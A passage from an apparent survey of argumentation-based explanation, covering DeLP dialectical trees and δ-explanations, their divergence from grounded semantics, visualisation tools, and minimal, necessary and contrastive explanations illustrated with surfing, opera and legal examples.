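- O2 (don't go): **U**
  - O1 (go): **D**
    - O4 (don't go): **U**
  - O3 (go): **D**
    - O4 (don't go): **U**

- O4 (don't go): **U**

A claim is warranted if at least one argument for it is the undefeated root of its own tree. DeLP answers "yes" if the query is warranted and "no" if its negation is. Both arguments for going have defeated roots, and both arguments against have undefeated ones. The answer to "should Bob go?" is therefore "no", and the answer to "should Bob not go?" is "yes". These are the same results that the grounded procedure gave. (Showing all four trees to the user is DeLP's way of explaining the answer.)

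The answer to a query is "undecided" when neither the query nor its negation is warranted, as with "will there be many surfers?" The tree for M has one child, N, which is a blocking defeater. The only possible reply to N is M, but the conditions forbid using M again. N is therefore an undefeated leaf, and M is defeated. In the tree for N, the roles are reversed and N is defeated. The query "will there be few surfers?" is also undecided, because the only argument for that claim depends on N.

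If a user asks whether the beach is closed and DeLP's knowledge base has no such term, DeLP answers "unknown" without building any trees.

### From arguments to claims

DeLP marks both M and N as defeated, while the grounded procedure labels both undecided. DeLP has only two marks for arguments and uses "undecided" only when it turns those marks into an answer about a claim. In general, the status of a claim is distinct from the status of any one argument for it.

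A claim can still be accepted when some of the arguments for it are defeated, as long as one is undefeated. Defeating every argument for a claim does not establish its negation. Suppose the sea is flat, so the surfing knowledge base no longer has an argument that the day is nice. It still has the argument from clouds to rain to a bad day, which the dry-season argument defeats outright. But the dry-season argument shows only that it will not rain, not that the day is nice, so the query "is it a nice day for surfing?" gets the answer "undecided". "Undecided" can therefore mean that the only argument on the question was defeated, as well as that the arguments are deadlocked or that there are none.

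DeLP never warrants both a claim and its negation, but it can warrant a set of claims that a strict rule makes impossible together. García and colleagues construct such a case using letters for the claims, and a dinner party can show the same pattern. Ann has said she will come, so she probably will. If Ann comes, Ben normally comes too. It is a Monday, when the table is normally not full. Under one strict rule, if Ann and Ben both come, the table is full. Under another, if Ann comes and the table is not full, Ben is not there.

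Suppose the rule about Ben ranks highest, the rule about Mondays second and the rule about Ann lowest. Suppose also that the system compares arguments by the weakest of their last defeasible rules. The argument that the table is full depends on the rule about Ann, so it loses to the argument from Mondays. The argument that Ben is not coming also depends on the rule about Ann, so it loses to the rule that Ben follows Ann. DeLP therefore accepts that Ann is coming, that Ben is coming and that the table is not full.

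Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Caminada and Amgoud, who proposed standards of rationality for argumentation systems, think accepted claims should always conform to the strict rules. García and Simari think this is necessary only for claims that nothing can attack. When a premise of a strict rule is only probable, it may be reasonable to accept the premises but not the conclusion, since a person can think each of three claims likely and still doubt that all three are true. But a user who reads the three answers side by side will probably think the system has made a mistake.

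### When different arguments support the same claim

When there are several extensions, they can all support the same claim by different arguments. In the example of John's ring and late nights, if neither piece of evidence outranks the other, one preferred extension contains the argument that he is married and the other contains the argument that he is a bachelor. Neither a married man nor a bachelor is a widower, so both extensions support the claim that John is not a widower, each by a different argument.

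Under García and colleagues' definition, a claim is sceptically justified only if a single argument for it belongs to every extension. No argument for the claim that John is not a widower belongs to every extension, so the claim is only credulously justified. Under a looser definition, which requires only that every extension contain some argument for the claim, it is sceptically accepted. Logicians call such a claim a floating conclusion.

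The looser definition can accept a claim even when both sides are wrong. It is appealing because the claim seems to hold whichever side is right. But a widower might well keep wearing his ring and go out with his friends in the evening, which would account for all the evidence about John. The agreement between the two arguments would then be worthless, because each depends on a premise that the other disputes and neither premise is true.

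The looser definition is safer when the alternatives cover every possibility. For example, if the café opens whether or not there are many surfers at the beach, then it will open. A system that has only the graph of attacks cannot distinguish this case from John's, which is a reason to prefer the stricter definition by default.

DeLP and the grounded extension both give a cautious result for John. In DeLP's tree for "he is married, so he is not a widower", the bachelor argument is a blocking defeater and no proper defeater defeats it, so the root is defeated. The root of the other tree is defeated in the same way, so DeLP's answer is "undecided".

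### Where DeLP and grounded semantics disagree

DeLP's marking agrees with the grounded procedure on Bob's evening, but the conditions on argumentation lines can make the two diverge. An example from García and colleagues shows how, and it translates easily into a surfing competition:

- **A:** the organizers have hired the judges, so they are ready, so the competition will go ahead.
- **B:** the forecast is for a storm, so the waves will be dangerous, so the competition will not go ahead.
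- **C:** the lifeguard's report indicates that the waves will not be dangerous.

The forecast and the lifeguard's report are equally reliable, so C is only a blocking defeater of B. Suppose first that the designer has not ranked safety against readiness. Then B is a blocking defeater of A, so the reply to B must be a proper defeater. C is not one, so the line stops at B. A is defeated, and the answer is "undecided".

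Now suppose the designer gives safety more weight by ranking the rules in B above those in A. B becomes a proper defeater of A. This removes the restriction on the next reply, so C can join the line. The forecast cannot be used against C, because one blocking defeater cannot directly follow another. C is therefore undefeated, so B is defeated and A is undefeated. Giving safety more weight has led to the defeat of the safety objection, and DeLP's answer is now that the competition will go ahead.

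The grounded procedure leaves A undecided under both rankings. The forecast and the lifeguard's report conflict, and neither prevails, so B is undecided, and therefore A is too.

The difference comes from the burden of proof. The grounded extension can be worked out as a game between a proponent, who moves first, and an opponent. The opponent can reply with any defeater, but the proponent must reply with an argument that defeats the opponent's last one and is not defeated by it, and cannot repeat an argument. A player with no move loses, and an argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when a proponent who starts with it can always win. In the competition, the opponent can answer C with the forecast, and the proponent has no reply. DeLP's fourth condition restricts both sides equally, so the opponent cannot make that move.

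A second disagreement comes from the requirement that interfering arguments be concordant. For example, argument A supports *p*; B supports *q* and from it not-*p*; C supports *r* and from it not-*q*; and D supports not-*q* and from it not-*r*. In the tree for A, B is an objection and C is the reply. D would defeat C, but B and D would then be interfering arguments in the same line, and B depends on *q* while D depends on not-*q*. The second condition therefore excludes D, and A is undefeated. In the tree for C, however, B is absent, so D can enter and defeat C.

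DeLP therefore accepts A because C counters the objection to it, even though DeLP does not accept C. In Dung's terms, the set of accepted arguments is not admissible, because it does not defend all its members. This makes these trees awkward as explanations, because a user who sees C as the winning reply in the tree for A will find C rejected when they ask about it.

The concordance requirement makes sense for the supporting arguments, since a case that contradicts itself is a bad case. It is harder to justify for the objections, because they may come from opponents who disagree with each other, and a claim can face two real difficulties even if the two could not occur together.

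García, Prakken and Simari propose replacing DeLP's conditions on argumentation lines with the rules of the grounded game. Their proposal carries some weight because García and Simari designed DeLP. They find that the grounded game also gives the intended results in the examples that García and Simari originally used to motivate the conditions. The change would return DeLP to the approach of its predecessor, which Simari and Loui published in 1992 and which Dung showed to be equivalent to grounded semantics. DeLP's designers abandoned that approach in 1998, when they introduced the conditions.

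The three authors also prove that, with this change, DeLP accepts the same arguments that ASPIC+, another rule-based argumentation system, accepts under grounded semantics. The proof assumes that the two systems use matching definitions of attack and matching preferences, and that ASPIC+ adopts DeLP's requirements that arguments be minimal and consistent. The change would make the set of accepted arguments admissible, but it would not fix the problem in the dinner party example. The arguments that Ben is coming and that the table is not full have no defeaters, so the grounded game accepts both on the first move.

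## How does the graph become an explanation of a query answer?

DeLP explains an answer by showing the user the marked dialectical trees behind it. García and colleagues call these trees, taken together, a dialectical explanation, or δ-explanation. They define it for any argumentation framework that restricts its lines of argument, and use a rule-based system as the worked example.

A query Q may have several arguments in its favour and several for its negation, not-Q. Each of them is the root of its own tree, and the δ-explanation sorts the trees into three sets:

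- **U(Q)** contains the trees for Q whose root is undefeated. Any one of them is enough to warrant Q.
- **U(not-Q)** contains the trees for not-Q whose root is undefeated.
- **D(Q)** contains the trees for either Q or not-Q whose root is defeated.

The explanation is the triple E(Q) = (U(Q), U(not-Q), D(Q)). U(Q) and U(not-Q) cannot both have members, because DeLP never warrants both a claim and its negation. If the user asks about not-Q instead, the first two sets swap places and D(Q) stays the same, so both questions produce the same trees.

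For the surfing knowledge base, the sets have these sizes:

| Query | Answer | U(Q) | U(not-Q) | D(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I go surfing? | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Am I busy? | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Will there be many surfers? | undecided | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Is it a nice day? (if the sea is flat) | undecided | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Am I ill? | undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the beach closed? | unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 |

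The answer is "yes" when U(Q) has a member and "no" when U(not-Q) has one. If both are empty, the answer is "undecided", or "unknown" when the knowledge base lacks the term.

The three "undecided" rows show what the triple adds to the one-word answer. The query about many surfers has one defeated tree for each side, while the query about a nice day has only one defeated tree. The query about illness has no trees, because the knowledge base has a strict rule that someone who is ill should not go surfing but no information about whether the user is ill. A user who sees the trees can tell a deadlock from a failed argument or a lack of reasons. The user still needs the one-word answer, because an empty triple can mean either "undecided" or "unknown".

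### Assembling Bob's explanation

In the opera example, O2 (the birthday) and O4 (the baby) are arguments for staying at home, and the roots of their trees are undefeated. O1 (the show) and O3 (the show with friends) are arguments for going, and the roots of their trees are defeated. If each label stands for the tree with that argument at its root, the explanation for "Bob should not go" is

E(don't go) = ({O2, O4}, ∅, {O1, O3}).

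*Defeasible logic programming* also counts two arguments on each side and includes all four trees. In plain sentences, the explanation might read:

> Bob should not go to the opera. A friend is bringing her baby, which makes the opera a bad idea, and nothing in the knowledge base defeats that reason. It is also Bob's birthday, so friends will come and he would probably stay at home. The show is a reason to go, and so is the show together with the friends. Either would defeat the birthday reason, but the reason based on the baby defeats both.

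This version mentions each argument once, whereas the four trees repeat them, and six of the trees' 13 nodes are O4. The repetition lets a reader check each tree on its own, but it hides how simple the case is, since the baby settles every dispute.

Neither version shows which rules outrank which. The drawings in *Defeasible logic programming* use a single-headed arrow for a proper defeater and a double-headed one for a blocking defeater, so Bob can see that the baby argument outranks the others. If he thinks a baby is no obstacle to an evening at the opera, he would want to challenge the ranking of the rules, and he would have to look for it in the knowledge base.

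### Which birds fly?

A query can contain a variable. For example, a user can ask flies(X), which means "which individuals fly?" In *Defeasible logic programming*, the knowledge base for this example mentions three individuals, Tina, Rob and Little. DeLP substitutes each name for X, answers the three resulting queries, and returns a δ-explanation for each. It does not substitute names from outside the knowledge base, because a query such as flies(mac) would only get the answer "unknown".

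Rob is a bird, and birds normally fly, so DeLP warrants that Rob flies. Little is a chicken, and chickens normally do not fly, so DeLP warrants that Little does not. DeLP also warrants that Tina flies.

DeLP then combines the three results into one answer. It answers "yes" if the query is warranted for at least one individual, and "no" only if the answer is "no" for all of them. It answers "undecided" if no individual gets a "yes" and at least one gets an "undecided", and "unknown" if there are no names to substitute.

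By this definition, "which individuals fly?" and "which individuals do not fly?" both get the answer "yes". The answers don't contradict each other, because Tina and Rob fly and Little does not, but the user has to open the explanations to find out which individuals each "yes" refers to.

The number of explanations can also grow quickly. If a query has two variables and the knowledge base has 50 names, there are 2,500 combinations to explain, although many of the triples may be empty.

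### Asking "what if?"

DeLP can run as a server that other programs consult. The server stores a public knowledge base, and a client can send a contextual query, which includes private facts and rules. The server combines these with the public knowledge base to answer the query, then discards the private information so that it never affects another client's answer.

The example in *Defeasible logic programming* is a server for renting property. Its rules treat a convenient number of bedrooms as a reason to consider a property suitable, and a high price as a reason against. Both depend on the client, who supplies the missing information:

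| Client's private facts | Property | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Single, can afford $3,000 | p2 | no |
| Single, can afford $4,000 | p2 | yes |
| Grown children, can afford $4,000 | p2 | no |
| Grown children, can afford $4,000 | p3 | no |
| Grown children, can afford $9,000 | p3 | yes |

Comparing two rows that differ in one fact gives a "what if" explanation. A single client with $3,000 learns that another $1,000 would make p2 suitable. A client with grown children and $4,000 learns that p2 would be suitable for a single person on the same budget, so the obstacle is the client's household. Clients can send rules as well as facts. When the client with grown children also sends a change to the two-bedroom rule, the answer for p2 becomes "yes".

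DeLP requires the facts and strict rules to be consistent, but a client's facts may contradict the server's. Each item a client sends therefore comes with an operator for combining it with the stored knowledge base. García and Simari define three operators as examples. One gives priority to the client's facts and temporarily removes any stored fact that contradicts them. Another gives priority to the stored facts. The third removes information from the knowledge base for the duration of the query. The server applies the items in order, and a different order can give a different answer. For example, if a client sends "it is raining" and then "it is not raining", both with priority over what is stored, the second replaces the first.

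These three operators work only on knowledge bases without strict rules. In the surfing example, if a client added the fact "I am working", it would contradict what follows from the strict rule about holidays, even though it would not directly contradict any stored fact.

The opera knowledge base has no strict rules, so the removal operator can answer the question "what if the friend left the baby at home?" Without that fact, DeLP cannot build O4, and the explanation becomes

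E(don't go) = (∅, {O1, O3}, {O2}).

By comparing this triple with the original one, Bob can see that the advice depends on the baby. He could also learn this from the original trees by crossing out O4 wherever it appears and marking them again, but few users would do that.

García and Simari present contextual queries as a service for software agents, not as part of the δ-explanation. Combining the two would be natural, but the user would have to know which fact to vary, because the server only answers the "what if" questions a client asks and does not search for facts that would change the answer.

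### The case for showing every tree, and its limits

*Defeasible logic programming* compares an answer to the tip of an iceberg, since there may be several trees behind it. García and Simari think a user can understand the answer only by seeing which arguments DeLP generated and how they relate. Defeated arguments matter because the user may have had one of them in mind. If Bob wonders whether DeLP took the show into account, he can see from the trees in D(Q) that it did, and what defeated the argument about the show.

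Their other reason is debugging. When a program gives an unexpected answer, the programmer can look through the trees for the mistake. In the surfing competition example, giving safety more weight unexpectedly led DeLP to allow the event. A programmer who compared the trees from before and after the change would see the lifeguard's report as a new reply to the storm forecast, which would lead them to the condition on blocking defeaters.

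However, a δ-explanation is complete only in the sense that it contains every tree DeLP generated for the query. It leaves out at least three things that a user might look for:

- **Attacks that failed.** The tree for O3 omits the failed attack from O2, so a user cannot tell from it that DeLP considered the objection.
- **Arguments that DeLP never built.** A programmer who wonders why the rule about working on Mondays had no effect will find no trace of it.
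- **Facts and strict rules.** The answer to "is it true that I am not working?" is "yes", but the conclusion follows from a fact and a strict rule, so the tree is a single node with an empty argument inside.

The opposite complaint is that the trees contain too much. A tree repeats an argument on every line that leads to it, so it can be far larger than the graph it comes from. Suppose an argument has two defeaters, both of those share the same two defeaters, and so on for ten levels. The graph has only 21 arguments, but if every line is acceptable, the tree has 2,047 nodes and 1,024 lines. No user will read a tree that large, and a programmer looking for a mistake would have trouble with it too.

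Borg and Bex (2024) argue that an explanation should contain only relevant arguments, meaning those that influence whether the argument in question is accepted, by attacking it or defending it. They make this point about explanations that present a whole extension, which may include arguments on unrelated subjects. A δ-explanation does better by this standard, because every node belongs to a line of attack and defence that starts from the query. Bob's explanation would not include an argument about surfing, even if the same knowledge base contained one. Its problem is repetition, along with branches that make no difference to the result, such as the O2 branch in the tree for O1. (Smaller explanations, which cut such branches, have a literature of their own.)

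Even a small tree may be hard for some people to read. Ho and Schlobach (2025), in *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation*, object that abstract dialectical trees require a deep understanding of formal arguments and are impractical for non-experts. They were writing about a system based on deductive logic, but a novice would have similar trouble with DeLP's triangles and its U and D marks. They also object that many such trees show that one argument attacks another but not the steps in either. This objection applies less to DeLP, whose trees show the defeasible rules inside each argument.

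### What users of working tools see

Several programs let users explore these structures. *DeLP viewer*, by Escarza, Larrea and colleagues, interactively displays DeLP's whole reasoning process, including the internal structure of each argument. DAQAP, a web platform from 2019, draws two kinds of graph from a DeLP program. One shows the structures that DeLP builds, and the other shows the defeats as an abstract framework, for which the user can calculate extensions under Dung's semantics. Having both graphs is useful when DeLP and Dung's semantics give different results, as they do for the surfing competition.

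A successor, P-DAQAP, handles uncertain evidence. Leiva applies it to cyber threat analysis, where analysts work out who is attacking a network and how, in *Argumentation-based query answering under uncertainty with application to cybersecurity*. The knowledge base draws on public catalogues of attack techniques, software weaknesses and known vulnerabilities. One argument is that attackers are using the account discovery technique, because the hacking group APT29 (Cozy Bear) is active and uses it. The links between attack techniques and the measures against them are defeasible, since no measure is foolproof. An analyst might ask how probable it is that the organization should deploy a particular defence.

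P-DAQAP answers a query with a range of probabilities. It keeps a DeLP program separate from a probabilistic model of the evidence, and labels parts of the program with the conditions under which they hold. Each possible combination of conditions is a "world", with its own probability and its own version of the program. DeLP answers the query in every world. If the worlds where DeLP warrants the query have a total probability of 0.6, and those where it warrants the negation total 0.3, the answer is between 0.6 and 0.7. The gap of 0.1 comes from worlds where DeLP warrants neither.

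The number of worlds doubles with every yes-or-no condition, so 30 conditions give about a billion worlds. Leiva therefore tested a shortcut that examines only a sample of them. The resulting range always contains the exact one, because leaving a world unexamined can only widen the range. The quality score ran from 0, for the useless answer "between 0 and 1", to 1, for the exact range.

The tests used randomly generated knowledge bases. With 20 conditions, or about a million worlds, 10,000 samples gave no significant improvement over 5,000. Many samples were repeats, so the system needed only 2,293 distinct worlds when the probability was widely spread and 469 when it was concentrated in fewer worlds. With 30 conditions, the exact range could not be computed, so the tests scored the approximation against a larger sample of 250,000 worlds. The real catalogue has 191 attack techniques and 385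 subtechniques, far too many for this method to handle at once. But the catalogue groups them by the attacker's tactic, and all but one tactic have at most 30 techniques, so Leiva considers problems of this size realistic.

These results concern the speed and accuracy of the answers. Explaining the answers is still a problem, because each world has its own program and therefore its own trees. A range calculated from 469 worlds could have 469 δ-explanations, and the argument that wins in one world may be missing from another. An analyst can inspect the reasoning in any one world, but no single graph explains the range.

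*AF-XRAY* (Xia and Bowers, 2025) tries to make abstract graphs easier to read through layout and colour. It colours accepted arguments blue, rejected ones orange and undecided ones yellow. It puts arguments without attackers in the bottom layer, the arguments they defeat in the next layer up, and so on. The reasons for an argument's status are therefore always below it. In the opera graph, O4 would be at the bottom, O1 and O3 above it, and O2 at the top.

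The program also uses arrow styles to show how each attack affects an argument's status. A solid blue arrow marks an attack that settles the status, a dashed blue arrow marks a successful attack on an argument already defeated in a lower layer, and a dotted grey arrow marks an attack that is irrelevant to any status. The attack from O2 on O1 would be dashed, because O4 has already defeated O1. The same redundant branch takes up most of DeLP's tree for O1, whereas AF-XRAY shows it as one dashed line.

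For undecided arguments, AF-XRAY looks for critical attacks, the smallest sets of attacks that a user could suspend to give every argument a definite status. Xia and Bowers illustrate this with *Pierson v. Post*, an American case about who owned a hunted fox. One argument is that pursuing a wild animal is not enough to own it, and another is that bodily seizure is not necessary. These two arguments attack each other, and the grounded extension leaves both undecided, along with three others. Suspending either of the attacks between them settles all five arguments.

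Here the program itself searches for the "what if" questions that change the result, whereas DeLP's contextual queries leave that search to the user. A lawyer can see from the search exactly which disagreement the case depends on, but not how to resolve it. Xia and Bowers note that the choice may depend on which social values a court puts first.

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in hiding the formal machinery, showing users sentences instead of symbols. The paper demonstrates the system on *Popov v. Hayashi*, a case in which two men claimed the same baseball. The knowledge base has 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, which produce 77 arguments and 24 attacks. One rule is that if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball when he was attacked, then normally he did. Another rule makes an exception because his testimony was inconsistent.

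The main screen lists the key conclusions as accepted, rejected, undecided or absent. "Absent" means that the knowledge base cannot derive the conclusion either way. Having a separate label for this keeps users from confusing a lack of arguments with a deadlock, as they might with DeLP's "undecided". The program accepts that Popov and Hayashi each have a legitimate claim to the ball, and rejects the conclusion that Popov has possession of it.

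When a user clicks "Explain", the program presents the reasoning as a game between a proponent and an opponent, based on grounded semantics. The proponent's card gives the argument for the conclusion, which the user can expand down to the facts. The opponent's challenges appear below it, and the proponent's replies appear below those. Each branch ends with a written outcome, for example that a challenge stands because there is no defence. To keep the tree small, the program shows only counterarguments that matter under grounded semantics, but it also lists opposing arguments whose attacks failed because of a preference. DeLP's trees leave these out.

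Users can switch assumptions and defeasible rules on and off, add facts, and change which of two conflicting rules takes priority. Before a switch takes effect, the program recalculates everything and shows which conclusions would change. If a user switches on an assumption about equity, for example, the conclusion that the two men should divide the proceeds equally goes from absent to undecided. Recalculating takes milliseconds for the built-in cases, so a user can try many changes and see which ones affect the conclusions.

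A language model translates a user's plain English into a proposed fact or rule, which the user must approve, and answers questions about the case from documents such as the court's ruling. The argumentation engine, not the language model, determines what follows from the knowledge base by calculating every status. Fixed templates generate the text of the "Explain" view, so that view reports the reasoning that produced the answer.

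The chat window offers a weaker guarantee. The server rejects any reply from the model that contains a quotation not found in the source, but a reply with accurate quotations could still misdescribe why the engine accepted a conclusion. A user who wants to know why Popov's claim succeeded should rely on the "Explain" view and treat the chat as a guide to it.

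## How much of the graph does an explanation need?

A full set of dialectical trees can be too large to read, so researchers have looked for smaller parts of the graph that still explain the answer. Their methods select different parts, and an example small enough to check by hand shows how. It is the surfing example with one extra argument, about a lawnmower:

- **a:** the waves are big and the user has spare time, so go surfing.
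- **b:** it is cloudy, so it will rain, so it is not a nice day.
- **c:** it is the dry season, so it will not rain.
- **d:** the grass has grown, so there is yard work to do, so the user is busy.
- **e:** a gardener is available, so the user has no yard work to do.
- **f:** the lawnmower is at the repair shop, so the user has no yard work to do today.

Arguments b and d attack a, c attacks b, and e and f each attack d. Nothing attacks c, e or f, so the grounded procedure accepts all three, rejects b and d, and accepts a. The set {a, c, e, f} is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

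### Dispute trees and related admissible sets

A system can explain why it accepts a by showing the extension that contains it, but the extension may include unrelated arguments, such as one about what to cook for dinner. To exclude these, Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni proposed using related admissible sets in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation* (2015). A set of arguments is related admissible if it is admissible and all its members defend one particular member, called the topic. An argument defends another by attacking one of its attackers or by defending one of its defenders. The topic also counts as defending itself.

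Three sets qualify with a as the topic: {a, c, e}, {a, c, f} and {a, c, e, f}. Adding the dinner argument to any of them would disqualify that set. The set {c, e} is admissible but not related admissible, because c and e are unrelated.

A dispute tree lays out a defence as a debate between a proponent and an opponent. The root is the proponent's argument. Below each of the proponent's arguments the tree shows every attacker, but below each of the opponent's it shows exactly one reply. The defence succeeds if no argument appears on both sides. One dispute tree for a is:

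- a (proponent)
  - b (opponent)
    - c (proponent)
  - d (opponent)
    - e (proponent)

The only other one has f in place of e. A DeLP tree would include both replies.

Limiting the proponent to one reply to each objection makes the explanation much smaller in larger graphs. For the earlier graph with ten levels of shared defeaters, a dispute tree has 125 nodes instead of 2,047. A related admissible set needs only six arguments, the root and one from each of the proponent's five later levels. The set is this small partly because it leaves out every objection, so unlike the dispute tree, it doesn't show which objection each reply answers.

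### Sufficient, necessary and minimal defences

Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, start from an extension and keep only the arguments in it that defend a, directly or through a chain. In the example, this gives {c, e, f}. They then ask which of these arguments the acceptance of a depends on, using two definitions:

- A set S is **sufficient** for accepting a if S is conflict-free, defends a against all its attackers, and contains only relevant arguments. A relevant argument attacks or defends a, directly or indirectly, and does not attack itself.
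- An argument is **necessary** for accepting a if it is relevant and no admissible set contains a without it.

Argument c answers only the objection about rain, while e and f each answer only the one about yard work. The sets {c, e} and {c, f} therefore answer both objections. Removing an argument from either set leaves an objection unanswered, so these are the two minimal sufficient defences. The full set {c, e, f} is sufficient but not minimal.

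Only c is necessary. The admissible sets that contain a are {a, c, e}, {a, c, f} and {a, c, e, f}. All three contain c, but the first lacks f and the second lacks e.

Each choice can mislead the user in a different way:

| Explanation | What the user may wrongly conclude | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| {c, e} | Going surfing means hiring the gardener | The broken mower also settles the yard work |
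| {c, f} | If the mower came back today, the advice would change | The gardener could do the work |
| {c} | Rain was the only objection | The yard-work objection and both replies to it |
| {c, e, f} | The advice needs all three | Either e or f would do without the other |

The extensions here do not distinguish needed arguments from spare ones. Grounded, preferred and stable semantics all give the same single extension, which contains c, e and f, so choosing the extension with the fewest defenders still gives {c, e, f}. The sufficiency test can drop a spare defender even though the system accepts it, and Borg and Bex prove that this test always allows an explanation at least as small as the one found by choosing among extensions.

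"Minimal" has two meanings in this literature. Suppose a neighbour could lend the user a mower (g attacks f), but the neighbour is away (h attacks g). Then {c, f, h} has no superfluous arguments, but {c, e} is smaller. Fan and Toni call an explanation "compact" if it has no superfluous arguments, and "minimal" if no other explanation has fewer arguments.

An argument may also have many minimal defences. If it faces five objections and each objection has three independent replies, there are 3⁵ = 243 minimal defences of five arguments each. Showing just one of them requires an arbitrary choice, while showing all the replies would take only 15 arguments. None of the 15 is necessary, so an explanation restricted to necessary arguments would be empty.

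### Explaining why an argument was not accepted

A user may instead ask why the system rejected the yard-work argument, d. Borg and Bex collect the arguments that attack d, directly or indirectly, and that the extension does not attack. These are e and f, and either is sufficient to keep d out of the extension. An indirect attacker can also be sufficient if no other argument interferes on the path from it to d.

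They call an argument necessary for a rejection if removing it from the graph would lead the system to accept the rejected argument. Thus c is necessary for the rejection of b, but neither e nor f is necessary for the rejection of d, because either would be enough on its own.

Two other methods handle this double cause differently. According to Borg and Bex, Fan and Toni look for a smallest set of arguments, or of attacks, whose removal would make the rejected argument admissible. For d, this means removing both e and f, or both of their attacks. Saribatur, Wallner and Woltran look for a part of the graph in which the argument fails and would still fail no matter how much of the rest were put back. For d, the attack from either e or f is enough. The first method is better for someone who wants to change the result, and the second for someone who only wants to be sure of it.

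### Why this claim and not that one?

People who ask "why?" often have an alternative in mind. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call the accepted argument the fact and the alternative the foil. Their contrastive explanation consists of the arguments shared by the explanation of why the fact is accepted and the explanation of why the foil is not.

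In the surfing example, the defenders of a are c, e and f. "Why go surfing, when it is cloudy?" has b as its foil. Only c explains the rejection of b, so the overlap is {c}, and the answer is that it is the dry season. "Why go surfing, when the grass needs cutting?" has d as its foil, and the overlap is {e, f}. Each answer leaves out some of the defenders, and the user's question determines which ones.

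Borg and Bex illustrate the method with an adapted version of a Dutch police system that identifies fraudulent web shops. A complaint normally leads to an investigation, and if the investigation finds a suspicious web address, the shop is normally fraudulent. The first rule does not apply if the complaint has been retracted, unless the police already know the owner. The second does not apply if the web address is on the chamber of commerce's register, unless the registration was recently withdrawn. Someone who asks why the shop counts as fraudulent despite the retracted complaint is told that the police know the owner, but nothing about the registration.

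If the user does not name a foil, the method uses all the direct attackers. For a, these are b and d, so the explanation grows back to {c, e, f}. The method also requires the fact and the foil to conflict, so a user who asks "why surfing and not cycling?" gets no contrastive explanation if the knowledge base contains no conflict between the two.

A counterfactual explanation gives a smallest change that would alter the result. Removing c would leave the objection about rain unanswered, and the system would reject a. Removing only e or only f would not change the result, but removing both would leave the yard-work objection unanswered, and the system would again reject a. The smallest removals are therefore {c} and {e, f}. Removing the attack from c on b, or the attacks from both e and f on d, would have the same effect. Any removal that changes the result must include at least one argument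 from each of the minimal defences, {c, e} and {c, f}.

Users can change facts more easily than arguments, and a fact can be necessary for a conclusion even when none of the arguments that use it is. Suppose that the gardener works only on Mondays and that the repair shop will return the mower on Tuesday. Both e and f then depend on the fact that it is Monday, so that fact is necessary for the advice, although neither argument is. *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) makes the same point about two attackers that share a premise.

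Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, define explanations of this kind for facts, rules and priorities. A fact-based explanation of a conclusion is a pair ⟨F⁻, F⁺⟩, where F⁻ contains facts to delete and F⁺ contains facts to add. The resulting facts must be consistent, the conclusion must no longer be justified, and no smaller change may have the same effect. (They call these explanations "contrastive", although they describe changes to the knowledge base.)

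In one example, a set of rules about an epidemic makes a lockdown obligatory. Changing the facts so that people wear masks would block the conclusion that the disease spreads, and therefore the obligation to lock down. The same change answers the question "why can't we have a normal life?" Deleting the ranking of the rules would also block the obligation. Explanations that vary the priorities can point a user to a disputed ranking, which DeLP's trees do not show.

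A counterfactual does not always tell users how to get a better outcome, because it may depend on something they cannot change. In the surfing example, the user can cancel the gardener but cannot change the season. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, put "why not?" and "what if?" questions in one family of explanations and questions about how to get a better outcome in another. They find that automated reasoning systems do not yet often answer the second kind.

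### How hard is it to find a small explanation?

Borg and Bex give an algorithm that computes their basic explanations in polynomial time, but the extensions must be computed first. The grounded extension is quick to compute. Deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and deciding whether it belongs to all of them is harder still. The number of extensions also matters, because Borg and Bex explain sceptical acceptance by collecting an argument's defenders from every extension. Twenty separate conflicts like the one about how many surfers to expect produce 2²⁰, or about a million, preferred extensions.

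Finding the smallest explanation can be hard even when the arguments' statuses are easy to calculate. Suppose an argument has 30 attackers, and 50 unattacked arguments reply to them. Each reply answers several attackers, and together the replies answer all 30. The grounded procedure accepts the argument almost at once, but finding the fewest replies that still answer every attacker is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

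A defence with no unnecessary arguments is much easier to find in a graph like this. The program can start with all 50 replies and go through them one at a time, discarding each one if the rest still answer every attacker. The result may be larger than the smallest defence, but a user is unlikely to care whether an explanation has seven arguments or six.

### Principles for choosing an explanation

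Liao and van der Torre compare explanation methods by which principles each one satisfies. In their theory, an explanation semantics labels each accepted argument in an extension with a set of arguments as its explanation. They propose seven principles and test two methods, Direct and Root. In the table, "no" means the method violates the principle in at least some graphs.

| Principle | Requirement | Direct | Root |
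|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Each accepted argument has one explanation in the extension | yes | yes |
| Acceptance | An explanation contains only accepted arguments | yes | yes |
| Indirect defence | Starting from the explanation and repeatedly adding whatever the set defends eventually reaches the argument | yes | yes |
| Direct defence | The explanation itself attacks every attacker of the argument | yes | no |
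| Minimality | No smaller part of the explanation would achieve indirect defence | no | no |
| Transitivity | If x helps to explain y, everything that explains x also helps to explain y | no | yes |
| Inheritance | Everything that explains an argument also explains one of its direct defenders | no | yes |

Both methods use a defence graph, whose nodes are pairs of arguments. In a pair ⟨x, y⟩, x attacks some attacker of y, and an argument without attackers is paired with the empty set. One pair attacks another if either of its arguments attacks either argument in the other pair. The program finds the extensions of the defence graph in the usual way and reads the explanations from their pairs.

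The surfing example produces six pairs: ⟨∅, c⟩, ⟨∅, e⟩, ⟨∅, f⟩, ⟨c, a⟩, ⟨e, a⟩ and ⟨f, a⟩. None attacks another, so the only preferred extension contains all six. Direct explains an argument by the first members of its pairs, which gives {c, e, f} for a. Root follows chains of defence back to arguments that defend themselves. No argument in this example defends itself, so Root's explanation of a is empty.

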